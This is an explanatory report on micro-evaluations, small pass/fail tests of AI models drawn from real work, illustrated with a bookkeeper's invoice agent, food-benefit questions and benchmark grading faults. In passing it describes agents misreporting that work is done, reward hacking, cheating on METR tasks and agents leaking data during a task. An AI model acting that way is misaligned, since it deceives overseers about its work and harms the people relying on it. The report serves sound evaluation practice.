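# Micro-evaluations: small pass/fail tests of AI models on real work tasks

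## What a micro-evaluation is and where the practice comes from

A micro-evaluation is a small set of narrow tests for an AI model, drawn from the real work of one person or team. It may contain a dozen tests or a hundred, and the model either passes or fails each one. People build micro-evaluations to answer practical questions, such as which language model to use for a job or whether rewording an instruction improved the results, rather than to measure a model's general capability.

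The term *evaluation*, often shortened to *eval*, is much broader than *micro-evaluation*. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by Claude's developer, Anthropic, defines an evaluation as a test that gives an AI system an input and then applies grading logic to its output to measure success.

A bookkeeper at a small firm might receive supplier invoices by email and hand them to an AI agent, a language model that can use tools such as a mailbox and an accounting program. The agent enters each clear invoice in the ledger, the firm's record of what it owes and has paid. If anything about an invoice is unclear, the agent emails the supplier a question instead of entering the invoice.

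A *case* is one test, with a fixed input and a fixed condition for passing. For example, the input might be a saved email with an invoice for 1,240 euros attached, and the case passes if the ledger ends up showing that amount owed to the supplier. A *trial* is one attempt at a case. A case usually needs several trials, because a language model can respond differently to the same input. A *check* is a single true/false question about the output, such as whether the amount is 1,240.00, and a case may have more than one. The *oracle*, a term from software testing, is whatever decides whether the output is right. It can be a program, a stored answer, a written rule or the bookkeeper. The *transcript* is the full record of a trial, including its messages, tool calls and results.

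The transcript can mislead, because an agent may report that an invoice is in the ledger when it isn't. Anthropic therefore separates the transcript from the final state of the environment. In its example, an agent may say that it has booked a flight, but it passes only if the reservation is in the database. Similarly, the bookkeeper needs to check the ledger itself.

One task in *AppSci-Bench* (2026) is quite similar to the bookkeeper's test. A model has to build an agent that reviews supplier invoices and flags the ones a human should stop. The test uses 60 invoices, each with a known correct label. A program determines 80% of the score by checking whether the flags are right, how many of the bad invoices the agent caught, and whether it named the right kind of fault. A language model determines the other 20% by grading the agent's written reasons. The model being tested isn't given the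 rule for what to flag and has to learn it by asking the customer.

### Why a public score is weak evidence about a particular job

Most published AI scores come from benchmarks, standardised tests that put the same questions to every model. Benchmarks have steered the field. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) traces the "deep learning revolution" to a 2012 benchmark called ImageNet, on which a neural network classified images far better than rival programs. A shared test lets strangers compare systems, but it isn't designed to show a bookkeeper whether a given model will enter her firm's invoices correctly.

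A model's score can vary widely between types of work, as the tables for Surge AI's *DAYJOB* and its sister benchmarks show. In autumn 2026, OpenAI's GPT 6 Astra scored 81.6% on research mathematics and 4.8% on 50 professional tax assignments. Some of that gap comes from strict grading, since an attempt at a tax assignment passes only if it meets 95% of the criteria. Surge also sells data to AI developers, and hard benchmarks help that business. Strict grading less easily explains why the models rank differently on different tasks. Google's Gemini 4 Argon came first on spreadsheet questions and ninth on tax, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 led on tax but scored nine percentage points below Gemini on spreadsheets. A firm that chose its model from one of these two tables would have chosen badly for the other kind of work, although accountants do both.

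*Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), a review of 88 sources on testing language models, states that models' rankings on exam questions are a poor guide to how they behave in a retrieval pipeline, a system that looks up documents before it answers.

Public benchmarks also cover bookkeeping. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) gave nine leading models 160 tasks, such as reconciling accounts and posting transactions, inside mock accounting systems with their own spreadsheets and PDFs. The best model met 56.4% of the experts' criteria on average, but no model completed more than 2.6% of the tasks on all eight of its tries. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, found a similar gap in June 2026 on office projects with thousands of messy input files. The model with the highest share of passed checks satisfied every criterion on only 3% of tasks. Newer models have come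 out since, so the exact figures will have changed. The average share of criteria met is the wrong measure for someone deciding whether to let a model handle invoices, because a ledger entry with the right supplier but the wrong amount is still wrong.

Even benchmarks meant to copy real work leave much of it out. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed three of them for the research group Epoch AI. In all three, the model gets a single prompt, works alone and hands in its result, with no chance to ask what the client meant. The tasks also stand apart from any company's policies and processes. These are what make the bookkeeper's invoices hard: one supplier always bills in dollars, another sends every invoice twice, and the owner wants to see anything above a certain sum. Brand and Burnham still expect usefulness to rise along with scores. That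 seems right, so a public score is a sensible way to draw up a shortlist of models.

People also want different things from a model. *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) compared model rankings based on individual users' preferences with the ranking based on everyone's pooled preferences. For most users the two were almost uncorrelated, and the paper calls a single global leaderboard "actively misleading" for choosing a model. Each user's ranking rests on far fewer votes than the pooled one, so part of the mismatch is probably noise. The rankings also record which answers people liked, and those can be wrong.

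Public test questions also leak into training data. According to the newsletter *BYOB*, OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of fixing software bugs, in February 2026. Three leading models could reproduce the original fixes from memory, given only a task's ID and a brief hint. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026), in its advice to organisations that build their own tests, points out that tasks from a private code repository start largely free of this problem. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) suggests four questions to ask about any public score: how old the tasks are, how strong the oracle (the check that decides pass or fail) is, who ran the test and on what kind of work, and what the same procedure shows on the team's own finished work. The bookkeeper already has such finished work in last quarter's emails and the matching ledger entries.

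### From private test sets to a recipe

Some programmers had stopped waiting for a better public test by early 2024. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini (2024), in *My benchmark for large language models*, released nearly 100 tests taken from past conversations with such models. Where a real request depended too heavily on its context for a machine to grade, Carlini wrote a smaller question that kept the essence of it. The simplest test is one line of code:

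`"Write hello world in python" >> LLMRun() >> PythonRun() >> SubstringEvaluator("hello world")`

The sign `>>` means "and then do". The line sends the request to the model, runs the Python program it returns, and checks whether the output contains "hello world". The quoted request is the input of the case, and the last step is the oracle. No one reviews the code itself. Other tests chain more steps together. In one, the model has to write a C program that draws an American flag. The test runs the program, has an image-reading model identify the flag, and counts a pass if the reply contains "United States" or "USA".

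Carlini openly described the test as personal, calling it "a benchmark for me". The requests were written plainly, without the elaborate prompting that people used at the time to get higher scores. Carlini didn't mind whether a model had memorised an answer or worked it out, as long as the answer was right. That is defensible for private use, and it makes leaked questions much less of a problem, but only while future requests resemble the stored ones. The test found, for example, that several models of that period could tell that a scrambled piece of JavaScript computed the first 20 prime numbers, but none could recognise a file in uuencode, an old format for sending data as text.

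The recipe for micro-evaluations comes from a discussion about chess. A strong amateur player played one game against each of the major language models and posted the results in April 2025 on LessWrong, a forum with many readers in AI research. The player argued that people who distrust benchmarks should test models themselves, by their own criteria. The post listed whether the model hallucinated in each game, for example by playing an impossible move, how many moves it lasted and how well it played.

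Chess is a convenient thing to score. The rules settle whether a move is legal, so a simple program can catch an illegal one. The quality of play has a number too, the *average centipawn loss*. A chess engine, a program that analyses positions, values each position in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. Let *b*ᵢ be the value for the player after the best available move at turn *i*, and *p*ᵢ the value after the move the player chose. Over *n* moves,

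average centipawn loss = (1/*n*) × Σ (*b*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ).

Perfect play scores 0, and giving away a third of a pawn per move scores about 33. The measures can rank players differently, even though nobody has to argue about the facts they record. OpenAI's o4-mini played nearly perfect chess but hallucinated after 15 moves, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 got through whole games without hallucinating but played less well and lost.

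Under the post, a user named lauriewired described running "micro-evals" for everyday work and said the main obstacle was that real tasks are fuzzy. No engine can give a ledger entry a precise numerical score. A wrong amount is easy to identify, but it is harder to decide how smudged a date must be before an invoice counts as unclear, or what makes a reply to a supplier good. Anthropic recommends cases on which two experts would independently reach the same verdict. Two bookkeepers would agree on whether the amount is right but might disagree on whether the reply is good.

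The way round this, for lauriewired, was to borrow from test-driven development, a habit among programmers of writing the test for a piece of code before the code itself. The comment boils it down to three rules:

1. Write the oracle first. If the result does not allow a true/false verdict, the task is "too mushy".
2. Shrink the scope of the task "until it breaks cleanly", so that a failure points to something definite.
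3. Keep revising the set as programmers revise their tests, and add a case whenever a model slips through or *reward hacks*, meaning that it satisfies the check without doing the work.

The promised payoff is a dashboard showing that a certain model "passes 92% of this subcategory of test". The subcategory matters because an overall pass rate can hide large differences between kinds of work. Suppose the bookkeeper has 25 cases with ordinary invoices and 10 with unclear ones, and a model passes 23 of the first group and 4 of the second. Its overall pass rate is 27 out of 35, or 77%, which is little help in deciding what work to give it. The separate rates are 92% and 40%, so the bookkeeper can consider giving the model the ordinary invoices and keeping the others. How far to trust a rate from 25 cases is a statistical question. The 92% in the comment is only an illustration. lauriewired published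 no cases or results with the rules, so support for them has to come from the reasoning behind them and from other people's experience.

Programmers were already gathering some of that experience. In the same month, Edward Yang, who blogs as ezyang, argued in *Why you should maintain a personal LLM coding benchmark* that the popular coding benchmarks test things most users do not need. Two of the three in Google's headline table for a new model drew on programming contests and teaching exercises. Yang was using Carlini's code to build a personal set of tasks that a leading model had failed. Yang wanted to run the set after each change to the standing instructions, and also whenever a new model appeared, at a cost of a few dollars. Yang also hoped that people would publish their sets, so that AI developers could see where their models fall short and anyone could build a benchmark from the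 pieces relevant to them. Publishing test sets is in tension with the argument for private tests, because a published case can end up in the next model's training data.

In July 2026 the programmer Simon Willison announced a small tool called smevals (Willison, 2026, *smevals*), built with the research lab Prime Radiant as a third attempt at the problem. The user writes almost nothing by hand, because a coding agent reads the tool's instructions and builds the test set. Willison says settling the vocabulary took longer than any other part of the project. The result overlaps with Anthropic's, since both use "task" for a case and "grader" for the part that applies the checks. In smevals, a "run" is the record of one trial, and a "config" is the model plus any settings under test, such as a different system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request). Running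 and grading are separate steps, so a user who finds a mistake in a check can correct it and regrade the old runs without paying for new ones. One sample set tests whether models can write haiku by checking that the reply has exactly three non-empty lines, but it doesn't test whether the poem is any good.

By September 2026 the idea had moved beyond programming. Every (2026), a company that publishes a newsletter about AI, announced that it was building a personal benchmark for each of its employees. It defines these benchmarks much as this report defines micro-evaluations, as custom tests of specific parts of a person's work against that person's own standard of quality. Every argues that public scores don't measure this. Two leading models had reached 96% and 93% on graduate-level science questions, but such scores don't measure whether a model places commas as a given editor would. The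 tests are based on corrections that employees already give AI systems during their work. After running his own benchmark, Mike Taylor, who runs evaluations at Every, was convinced that a smaller model could do much of his daily work.

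## Writing the pass/fail check before running the model

lauriewired's first rule, to write the oracle before anything else, comes from test-driven development. A programmer who works this way repeats a short loop: write a test for something the program can't do yet and watch it fail, write just enough code to make it pass, then tidy up the code and rerun the test to make sure it still passes. Suppose an online shop wants to take 10% off orders above 100 euros. The programmer first writes a test that a 200-euro order must come to 180 euros. The program still charges 200, so the test fails, and the programmer adds the discount. Watching the test fail can look like a formality, but a test that passes before the discount exists can't be testing the discount.

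With a language model, the middle step changes because the user can't write the missing code into the model. They can only change what surrounds it, such as the system prompt, the documents it receives and the tools it can use, or switch to another model. Propel's *Building a SNAP LLM eval*, a 2025 series about testing models on US food benefits, quotes Anthropic researcher Amanda Askell's version of the loop, which is to write down the tests and then find a system prompt that passes them. To tidy up once the tests pass, the user can shorten the prompt or try a cheaper model and check whether the tests still pass.

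The bigger difference is that a model's output varies from trial to trial, while the shop's program will charge 180 euros until someone edits it. One pass therefore shows only that the model can do the job, so the goal changes from making it pass to making it pass often enough. The check should always give the same verdict on the same output, and it should accept outputs that differ from a correct one only in ways that don't matter.

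### The oracle problem

To write a pass/fail check, someone must be able to tell a right output from a wrong one. Software engineers call this difficulty the *test oracle problem*. In 1982, the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker described an extreme form of it in *On Testing Nontestable Programs*. People write some programs because they don't know the answer, so they have nothing to compare the result with.

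Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a 2015 survey, give the problem a compact mathematical form. Let *a* be a record of what the tester did and how the system responded. *D*(*a*) is true if the oracle accepts that record. *G*(*a*) is true if the behaviour really was right, according to an imaginary oracle that never errs. Then

the oracle is *sound* if *D*(*a*) ⇒ *G*(*a*), and

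the oracle is *complete* if *G*(*a*) ⇒ *D*(*a*).

An oracle is sound if it never accepts wrong work (a *false pass*) and complete if it never rejects correct work (a *false fail*). Either property is easy to get alone, since an oracle that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. Barr and colleagues say that oracles in general can't have both.

A false pass can do the bookkeeper more harm than a false fail, because it may lead to an agent that puts wrong amounts in the ledger, while a false fail wastes a few minutes spent reading a transcript. That is a reason to make the check strict, but not too strict, because false fails can also make a good model look useless.

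A test doesn't need a complete theory of right behaviour. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) requires only a partial oracle that can determine whether a given test should have passed on a given version of the program. The paper also says it is unreasonable to assume that every system has a single true oracle, because engineers may differ on what behaviour is right. Such differences don't prevent a micro-evaluation from being useful, since it only has to represent the standard of the person or team that will use the results.

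It still matters where that standard comes from. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026) reviewed 83 oracles that use language models. The largest group, 35, judged results against a written description of what the software should do. Another 17 used existing code or tests, and 17 relied on the model's own knowledge alone. That last approach is risky for choosing a model, because the oracle may make the same mistakes as the model being tested. The bookkeeper can use last quarter's ledger entries instead, because a person made them.

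### Kinds of oracle and how each goes wrong

The simplest check looks for a stored answer. In the first part of Propel's series, the question is how much a person living alone can get in food benefits, and the check looks for "$292" in the reply. It would also pass a reply that gave $292 as last year's figure. Stored answers also go out of date. The programme's income limits change every October, and Propel found in February 2025 that most models still gave the previous year's. If nobody updates the answer key, the check will fail models that give the current limits.

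An executed test runs the model's output and checks the result. Someone who asks a model for a spreadsheet formula for late-payment fees can paste it into a sheet, enter three bills with known fees and compare the results. Such tests typically fail by covering too little. For example, the formula may be right for those three bills and wrong for one that falls due on 29 February. The same problem occurs on a larger scale in software. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, reports that agents' performance drops substantially when the scoring considers the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. The experiment was small and its exact numbers deserve little weight, but code can clearly pass its tests and still be unfit to use.

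A check of the final state tests the result of the model's work and ignores the model's own report. In *AI Evals*, a collection of answers to questions from their course, Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar give the example of an assistant that manages contacts. The tester asks it to add a person, then checks that the contacts database has exactly one record with the right details. This check would miss other changes, such as the assistant deleting a different contact. When the right outcome is that nothing changes, an assistant that does nothing will pass. TauBench, a published benchmark of customer-service agents, also counted empty responses as successful.

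Even when the right answer is unknown, a check can test a rule that the answer must obey. The software-testing site DevelopSense uses the example of the cosine function, whose values always lie between −1 and 1. A program that returns 4.2 is therefore wrong. Similarly, in a hospital rota, every shift needs a nurse, and no nurse can be on two wards at once. A program can check both rules quickly, but it will also accept a rota that gives one nurse every night shift in December. These checks tend to produce false passes, because obeying the rule is necessary but rarely enough to make an answer right.

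*Metamorphic testing* compares the outputs for related inputs. Barr and colleagues describe its use on search engines, where no one can list the right results for a query. If *A*₁ is the set of pages matching either of two terms, and *A*₂ the set matching just the first term, then

|*A*₂| ≤ |*A*₁|,

because adding an alternative can't reduce the number of matches. A search engine that returns fewer pages for "cats or dogs" than for "cats" has made a mistake somewhere. The bookkeeper could change the total on an invoice from 1,240 to 1,340 euros and require the amount in the ledger to rise by exactly 100. The weakness is consistent error: an agent that books both versions to the wrong supplier satisfies the relation perfectly. With a model, demanding identical outputs is usually too strict anyway, so researchers have tried looser relations, such as overlap between two sets of results or a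 statistical comparison over many runs. *Retromorphic Testing* (2023) lists metamorphic testing among the most influential partial oracles, which can check some inputs when no full specification exists.

A round-trip check converts the output back to its original form and compares it with the input. Someone who can't read Polish might have a model translate a letter into Polish, have the result translated back, and check that every date and sum of money is unchanged. This check can wrongly pass a model that leaves the letter in English, or wrongly fail a good translation because of an error made in translating it back. Comparing only the dates and sums at least avoids rejecting a translation for harmless rewording.

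Some failures are obvious, such as when the agent crashes or never finishes. Looking for these needs no specification but can miss silent faults (*Fail-Aware and Explainable Test Oracle Prediction*, 2026), such as a wrong amount in a ledger.

### Testing the check before testing the model

*The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* describes an oracle as a tool that helps a tester decide and that sometimes points to the wrong decision. It makes sense, then, to try the oracle on outputs whose correct verdict is already known. The procedure is short, and no model has to run:

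1. Write a *reference solution*, an output known to be right, and confirm that it passes.
2. Submit an empty answer and confirm that it fails.
3. Submit several wrong answers of the sort a hurried person might produce, and confirm that each one fails.
4. Give the task and some sample outputs to a second expert, and see whether that person reaches the same verdicts independently.

Anthropic explains that a reference solution shows that the task is possible and that the grading works. Testing the check on wrong answers can reveal whether it passes work that should fail. Husain and Shankar ask for at least one passing and one failing example for every condition in a check.

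For example, the bookkeeper's saved email might contain invoice 2207 from a supplier called Halden Paper, for 1,240 euros. The bookkeeper's first check is that *the ledger contains an entry for Halden Paper with the amount 1,240.00*. The bookkeeper then makes copies of the ledger and types in one right result and three wrong ones by hand. In the first wrong copy two digits are swapped, in the second the invoice appears twice, and in the third the currency is dollars.

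The one-sentence check accepts two of the three wrong ledgers. It never asks how many entries there are, and it never looks at the currency. It has another hole that these copies don't expose: if Halden Paper had also billed 1,240 euros last month, an agent could do nothing and pass. The second version is longer:

```
PASS only if all of these are true:
  every old ledger entry is still there, unchanged
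  there is exactly one new entry
  its supplier account is 4017 (Halden Paper)
  its invoice number is 2207
  its amount is 1240.00
  its currency is EUR
```

| Ledger after the trial | Correct verdict | First check | Second check |
|---|---|---|---|
| One new entry, 1,240.00 euros | pass | pass | pass |
| One new entry, 1,420.00 euros | fail | fail | fail |
| Two new entries, 1,240.00 euros each | fail | **pass** | fail |
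| One new entry, 1,240.00 dollars | fail | **pass** | fail |

The second check uses the supplier's account number because a check on the name could wrongly fail an agent for writing a reasonable variant, such as "Halden Paper Ltd".

Even the longer check can't detect a fake invoice or a needless email from the agent to the supplier. It also doesn't cover the expense category, which the bookkeeper could add if the firm has a fixed rule for it. For an *unclear* invoice, the agent should write to the supplier and leave the ledger unchanged, so an agent that did nothing would pass unless a further check looked in the mailbox for a message to that supplier. A program can easily find the message, but deciding whether it asks a sensible question takes judgement.

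On some questions, a second expert may reasonably reach a different verdict. Propel's *Beyond Average* presents five invented food-benefit applications for which the regulations are ambiguous. In one, a mother of two shares a flat with a former partner because neither can afford to move out. They say they shop and cook separately, but they share a fridge and the partner has sometimes paid part of the rent. If the partner counts as part of the household, the joint income is too high for benefits. Propel had a language model read the file in three roles. As a legal-aid attorney, it assigned 80% to "not in the household". As an eligibility worker and as the programme's director, it favoured verifying further, at 50% and 46% respectively.

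One model playing three roles can't show how often real experts disagree, although Propel did consult people who had made such decisions. But the example shows a kind of case where a stored answer would be a mistake. The tester can leave such a case out, or change the question to one the experts would agree on, such as whether a person should look at the file before anyone decides.

### What faulty checks did to published scores

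Professional test builders also make mistakes in their checks. CORE-Bench is a benchmark in which an agent receives the code and data behind a scientific paper, runs them, and answers questions about the results. In late 2025 Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% on it, then 95% after repairs to the grading and a change of set-up.

Anthropic tells this story mainly as a warning about grading, but *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, by the benchmark's developers, shows that roughly two thirds of the gain came from the set-up. The score rose from 42% to 78% when they replaced their own *scaffold*, the software that gives a model its tools and runs it as an agent, with Anthropic's Claude Code. Correcting the grading then raised it to 95%. The older Opus 4.1, however, scored almost ten percentage points higher with the developers' scaffold than with Claude Code, so a bookkeeper who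 compares models inside one agent program is comparing pairs of model and program, not the models alone.

The grading fault is a good example of a careful method breaking at its edge. The developers had run each task by hand three times and accepted any answer inside a 95% prediction interval, a range that should contain the next result 95% of the time. For *n* runs with mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, the usual formula is

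*m* ± *t* × *s* × √(1 + 1/*n*).

With three runs, *t* is about 4.3, so the range extends roughly 5*s* on either side of the mean. That is lenient when results vary between runs. But some of the papers' code gives exactly the same number every time, which makes *s* zero and shrinks the range to a single point. Tiny differences in the decimals then counted as errors. In Anthropic's example, the required answer was 96.124991…, so the grader rejected 96.12.

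Other tasks had instructions that allowed more than one reasonable reading, but the grader accepted only one. In all, the developers regraded eight tasks as correct and removed a ninth, which required a dataset from a web address that no longer worked. Most of these faults had gone unnoticed because the best agents scored about 20% when the benchmark was new, and such weak agents rarely got far enough to give a right answer in an unexpected form. An oracle that worked well with last year's model is therefore worth rechecking when a much better model arrives. All eight corrections turned fails into passes. Reviewing failures can reveal false fails, but it can't uncover false passes.

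Anthropic also describes a fault in METR's tasks. Several told the agent to improve something until it reached a certain score, but the grader required a result above that score. If the target was 90, for example, an agent that stopped at 90 as instructed would fail, while one that ignored the target and continued to 93 would pass. This penalised models, including Claude, for following instructions. A reference solution that scored exactly the target would have exposed the problem.

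When METR (2026) revised its collection of 170 tasks that January, it removed 15 and changed the definitions of 40 more, together nearly a third of the total. METR said the usual reasons were confusing descriptions, scoring errors and tasks that were easy to pass by cheating. Its estimates for individual models also changed, but METR added 73 tasks at the same time, so the change can't be attributed to the repairs alone. The rule for scoring cheating can by itself have a very large effect on an estimate. METR measures an agent's ability by the length of task, in human working time, that the agent completes successfully half the time. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the figure was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 if it counted as success, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026).

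### Faults in the way people write tasks

Even a flawless check can give a meaningless result if the task is badly written. The most complete list of such faults comes from Terminal-Bench, a public benchmark in which agents work at a computer's command line. *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (Bercovich, 2026) draws on months of reviewing other people's submissions. It attributes most of the faults to people writing tasks the way they write prompts, which are meant to help the agent succeed rather than test whether it can.

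This is why the first two faults on the list are instructions that a language model wrote and instructions that dictate every step. Both obscure the goal with advice. Bercovich wants a short statement of the end state, written as if for a smart colleague and complete enough that anyone who achieves it will also pass the tests. In a micro-evaluation, this rule applies to the input of each case rather than to the agent's standing instructions. The bookkeeper's agent will also use its standing instructions in daily work, so those should be as helpful as possible. But a real supplier's email doesn't hint at which line is the total, so the saved copy shouldn't either.

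Bercovich uses the term "clerical difficulty" for cases where an agent solves the problem but fails because it put a dollar sign in a field that should hold a plain number. Bercovich considers this an uninteresting way to fail on a benchmark of hard engineering problems. A bookkeeper may reasonably care more, because the accounting program might reject the entry. But a misread amount and a stray currency sign need different fixes, so each should have its own check.

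Hidden knowledge is harder to spot, because the person who writes a task already knows the answer. In Bercovich's example, a task writer plants spelling mistakes in invoice data and writes a reference solution that finds them by *Levenshtein distance*, the number of single-letter changes needed to turn one word into another. The solution works only because the writer chose mistakes that suit the method. It would fail on other typos that are just as likely in real life. A sound reference solution starts by investigating, using only what the agent can see. If the right entry for an invoice depends on something the supplier told the bookkeeper on the phone, the case is impossible, however obvious the answer seems to the bookkeeper.

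Some tests also check the wrong thing. Bercovich has seen tests that required a particular software library when the task had never mentioned one. Another task asked the agent to set file permissions so that only certain people could perform certain operations. One group of tests tried the operations to see who could perform them, which was the point of the task. A second group inspected the permission settings directly, and might have rejected different settings that worked equally well. Anthropic likewise advises grading what an agent produced rather than the steps it took. In a real office, though, some steps do harm even when the final result is correct. An agent that gets the ledger right but forwards the invoice to a stranger along the way hasn't done the job, so a forbidden action like that should have its own check.

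The last entry in the catalogue is an environment that lets the agent cheat, for instance by leaving the answer where the agent can read it. A later section covers this problem.

In Bercovich's most elaborate task, the agent had to install Windows XP inside a simulated computer. The test searched the virtual disk for 12 system files, compared a screenshot with known images of the login page, and looked for an image file that exists only if the installation created the right user account. An agent could have fooled any one of these checks, but fooling all three without installing Windows would be much harder. The task never made it into the official benchmark because it took too long to run.

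### A worked example from food benefits

Dave Guarino, who wrote Propel's series, was testing models' answers about SNAP, the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program, which helps Americans on low incomes buy groceries. Its rules vary by state, and a wrong answer can cost someone their food money. Guarino first used many models at length and took notes on what was good and bad in their answers. Guarino then wrote factual tests, because they are easy to automate and a model that gets the income limit wrong can't give good advice about a refused application. Guarino kept the cases in a spreadsheet that the program Promptfoo could read and run, so that experts who don't write code could add their own.

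An expert had to define a good answer first, because an accurate answer can still be bad advice. Asked for SNAP's asset limit, the most savings an applicant may have, a model can correctly give the federal figures of $2,750, or $4,250 for a household with an elderly or disabled member. But at the time only 13 states still applied the limit generally, so for most applicants those figures were misleading. They could discourage someone with $10,000 in the bank from applying for benefits they are entitled to. Propel therefore required a good answer to make clear that savings don't matter for most people. Checking the reply for a word such as "eliminated" is easy but will mislabel some answers. The alternative is to have another language model judge the reply.

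Later in the series, Guarino kept the grading mechanical by having the model answer YES, NO or REFUSE. Two cases describe the same person, with no income and $10,000 in savings, and differ only in the state. The right answer is NO for Texas and YES for California. The pair is a much stronger test than either case alone, because a model that treats savings as always disqualifying fails the California case, and one that guesses YES or NO at random passes both only a quarter of the time. In Propel's trials in early 2025, all the Anthropic and Google models passed the California case, while OpenAI's models either got it wrong or refused.

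One-word answers are easy to grade, but people who need help don't ask for them. When a model failed, Guarino often removed the restriction and read the longer reply to find out why, which sometimes suggested another test case. Propel could tolerate a refusal in a general comparison of models, but counted it heavily against a model meant for its own product, because a client who gets no answer may spend an hour on hold with a government office.

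The published set has 25 cases. The seven models in the first comparison scored between 48% and 80%, and all of them are long out of date. The cases stay useful longer than the scores if someone updates the answers when the rules change.

### Should the tests come before the agent?

Guarino quoted Askell's advice to write the tests first, but spent a long time with the models before writing any. Practitioners disagree about whether to start by writing tests or by spending time with the models.

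Anthropic recommends *eval-driven development*, which means writing evaluations for a planned ability before the agent has it, then working until the agent passes. Two engineers can read the same plan and expect different behaviour in edge cases, and writing the tests forces them to agree. A team that waits to write tests will have to work out what success means from a system already in use. Anthropic also builds features around abilities it is betting models will have in a few months. If the tests already exist when a new model comes out, a quick run shows which of those abilities it has.

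Husain and Shankar generally advise against writing the check first. They argue that ordinary software fails in predictable ways but a language model can fail in endlessly many, so tests written in advance will guard against imaginary errors and miss the real ones. They prefer to read a sample of real outputs first and write tests for the errors they find. They also worry that a detailed list of criteria narrows a reviewer's attention, and that people's standards shift as they read outputs. They make an exception when a team knows exactly what success looks like, for example when the assistant must never mention competitors.

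The objection is right that nobody can foresee every failure, but this matters more for some checks than for others. The bookkeeper's second check describes the one correct result, so it rejects a doubled entry, a wrong currency and any other mistake in those fields, including mistakes nobody has thought of. The bookkeeper still can't foresee which invoices will cause trouble. Nobody would think to invent a supplier who sends everything twice, so that case has to come from experience. The objection is strongest where success itself is hard to describe in advance, as with the tone of a message to a supplier. Writing several pages of rules about tone before anyone has seen the agent's emails would probably be wasted effort.

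Anthropic's argument also has a gap. Writing a test forces a decision, but a team that doesn't yet understand the work may decide wrongly and then spend weeks making the agent conform. Anthropic's own practice is less strict than its slogan. Its coding agent, Claude Code, began with quick changes based on feedback from staff and users, and the evaluations came later. For a first set, Anthropic advises using 20 to 50 simple tasks taken from real failures, which is close to what Husain and Shankar recommend. Neither side reports a comparison between teams that wrote tests first and teams that wrote them later. Husain and Shankar describe their answers as sharp opinions about what works in most cases.

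Much of the disagreement disappears once the order of work within a project is separated from the order within a case. A team can study an agent's output for weeks before deciding what to test, and still set the pass condition for each case before the next trial. Setting the condition first is useful whichever side is right about when to choose the tests, because a fluent answer already on the screen makes it tempting to loosen the condition.

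The bookkeeper can write the ledger check before choosing an agent, since the right entry for a clear invoice doesn't depend on how any model behaves. The same goes for a firm prohibition, such as never changing a supplier's bank details because of an emailed request. Rules for judging questions to suppliers can wait until there are real questions to read.

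## Cutting the task down until failures have one clear cause

Suppose the bookkeeper's agent must do six things to post an invoice: find the email, pick out the invoice among the attachments, decide whether it is clear enough to enter, read the figures, match the supplier to an account and write the entry. If it gets each step right 90% of the time, and a mistake at one step has no effect on the others, the chance that a whole run succeeds is

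0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53.

An agent that is fairly good at every step therefore gets nearly half of its invoices wrong, and you can't tell from a failed run which step to fix. On these assumptions, the first mistake comes at the first step in 21% of failed runs and at the last step in 13%, so guessing the faulty step is unlikely to work. About a quarter of failed runs contain more than one mistake.

Repairs are also hard to detect from whole runs. If the bookkeeper makes one step perfect, the success rate for whole runs rises only from 53% to 59%. Over 30 invoices that is about two extra passes, which could easily be luck. When the same step is tested alone, its success rate rises from 90% to 100%. A rate of 53% for whole runs would also fit an agent that does five steps perfectly but misreads the figures almost half the time, and that agent needs a quite different repair. This is the reasoning behind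 lauriewired's second rule, to shrink a task until it "breaks cleanly".

Multiplying the steps' success rates is a simplification, because real steps aren't independent and an agent sometimes catches its own mistakes. *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of coding agents that work at a command line, cites Mehtiyev and Assunção's analysis of 9,374 runs. Other studies had widely reported that longer runs fail more often, as the multiplication would suggest, but in this analysis the relationship reversed once the researchers accounted for task difficulty. Agents in successful runs stood out for gathering context and validating their work, both of which take extra steps.

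### Finding the mistake by reading

Reading the transcript to find out what went wrong can take a long time. According to *TrajAudit* (2026), the transcripts of coding agents often have 20 to 100 steps or more, and the average step has over 5,000 characters. A 100-step transcript is therefore about as long as a novel. The bookkeeper's transcripts should be much shorter, but even someone who reads every word may blame the wrong step for the failure.

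Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, measured how often this happens. They took 47 failed runs of a coding agent, rebuilt the state of the work at many points in each run, and restarted the agent from those points again and again. Let *V*(*t*) be the share of restarts after step *t* that end in success. The damage done at step *t* is then

Δ(*t*) = *V*(*t* − 1) − *V*(*t*).

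The researchers also had four OpenAI models read each transcript and mark the first mistake. At 66% of the marked steps, the agent's chance of success didn't drop at all. The models picked the step with the largest drop in only 7 of 188 answers. The two newest models also marked a mistake in eight out of ten successful runs. A human reader almost never did that, but there was also no drop at half of the ten human-marked steps they measured.

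Readers tend to notice a mistake when the agent acts on it, for instance by making a bad edit. The agent had usually gone wrong earlier, often by drawing the wrong conclusion from a file. In 35 of the 47 runs, the largest drop came at or before the agent's first edit.

In 30 of the 47 failures, however, the chance of success fell gradually over many steps, and no single step accounted for half of the loss. The study used one benchmark and two agent models from the same family, so the proportions may differ elsewhere. It also took an average of 331 restarts per failed run, far more than a bookkeeper would pay for. Still, the result suggests building cases in which only one thing can go wrong, rather than searching a long run for a single cause.

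### Ways to make a case smaller

The easiest way to simplify the task is to freeze its inputs. If the agent reads a live mailbox, trials on different days are different tests. The bookkeeper can save the email, the ledger and the list of suppliers, and use the same date in every trial if the answer depends on it. This doesn't shorten the task, but it rules out changed inputs as the cause of a changed result.

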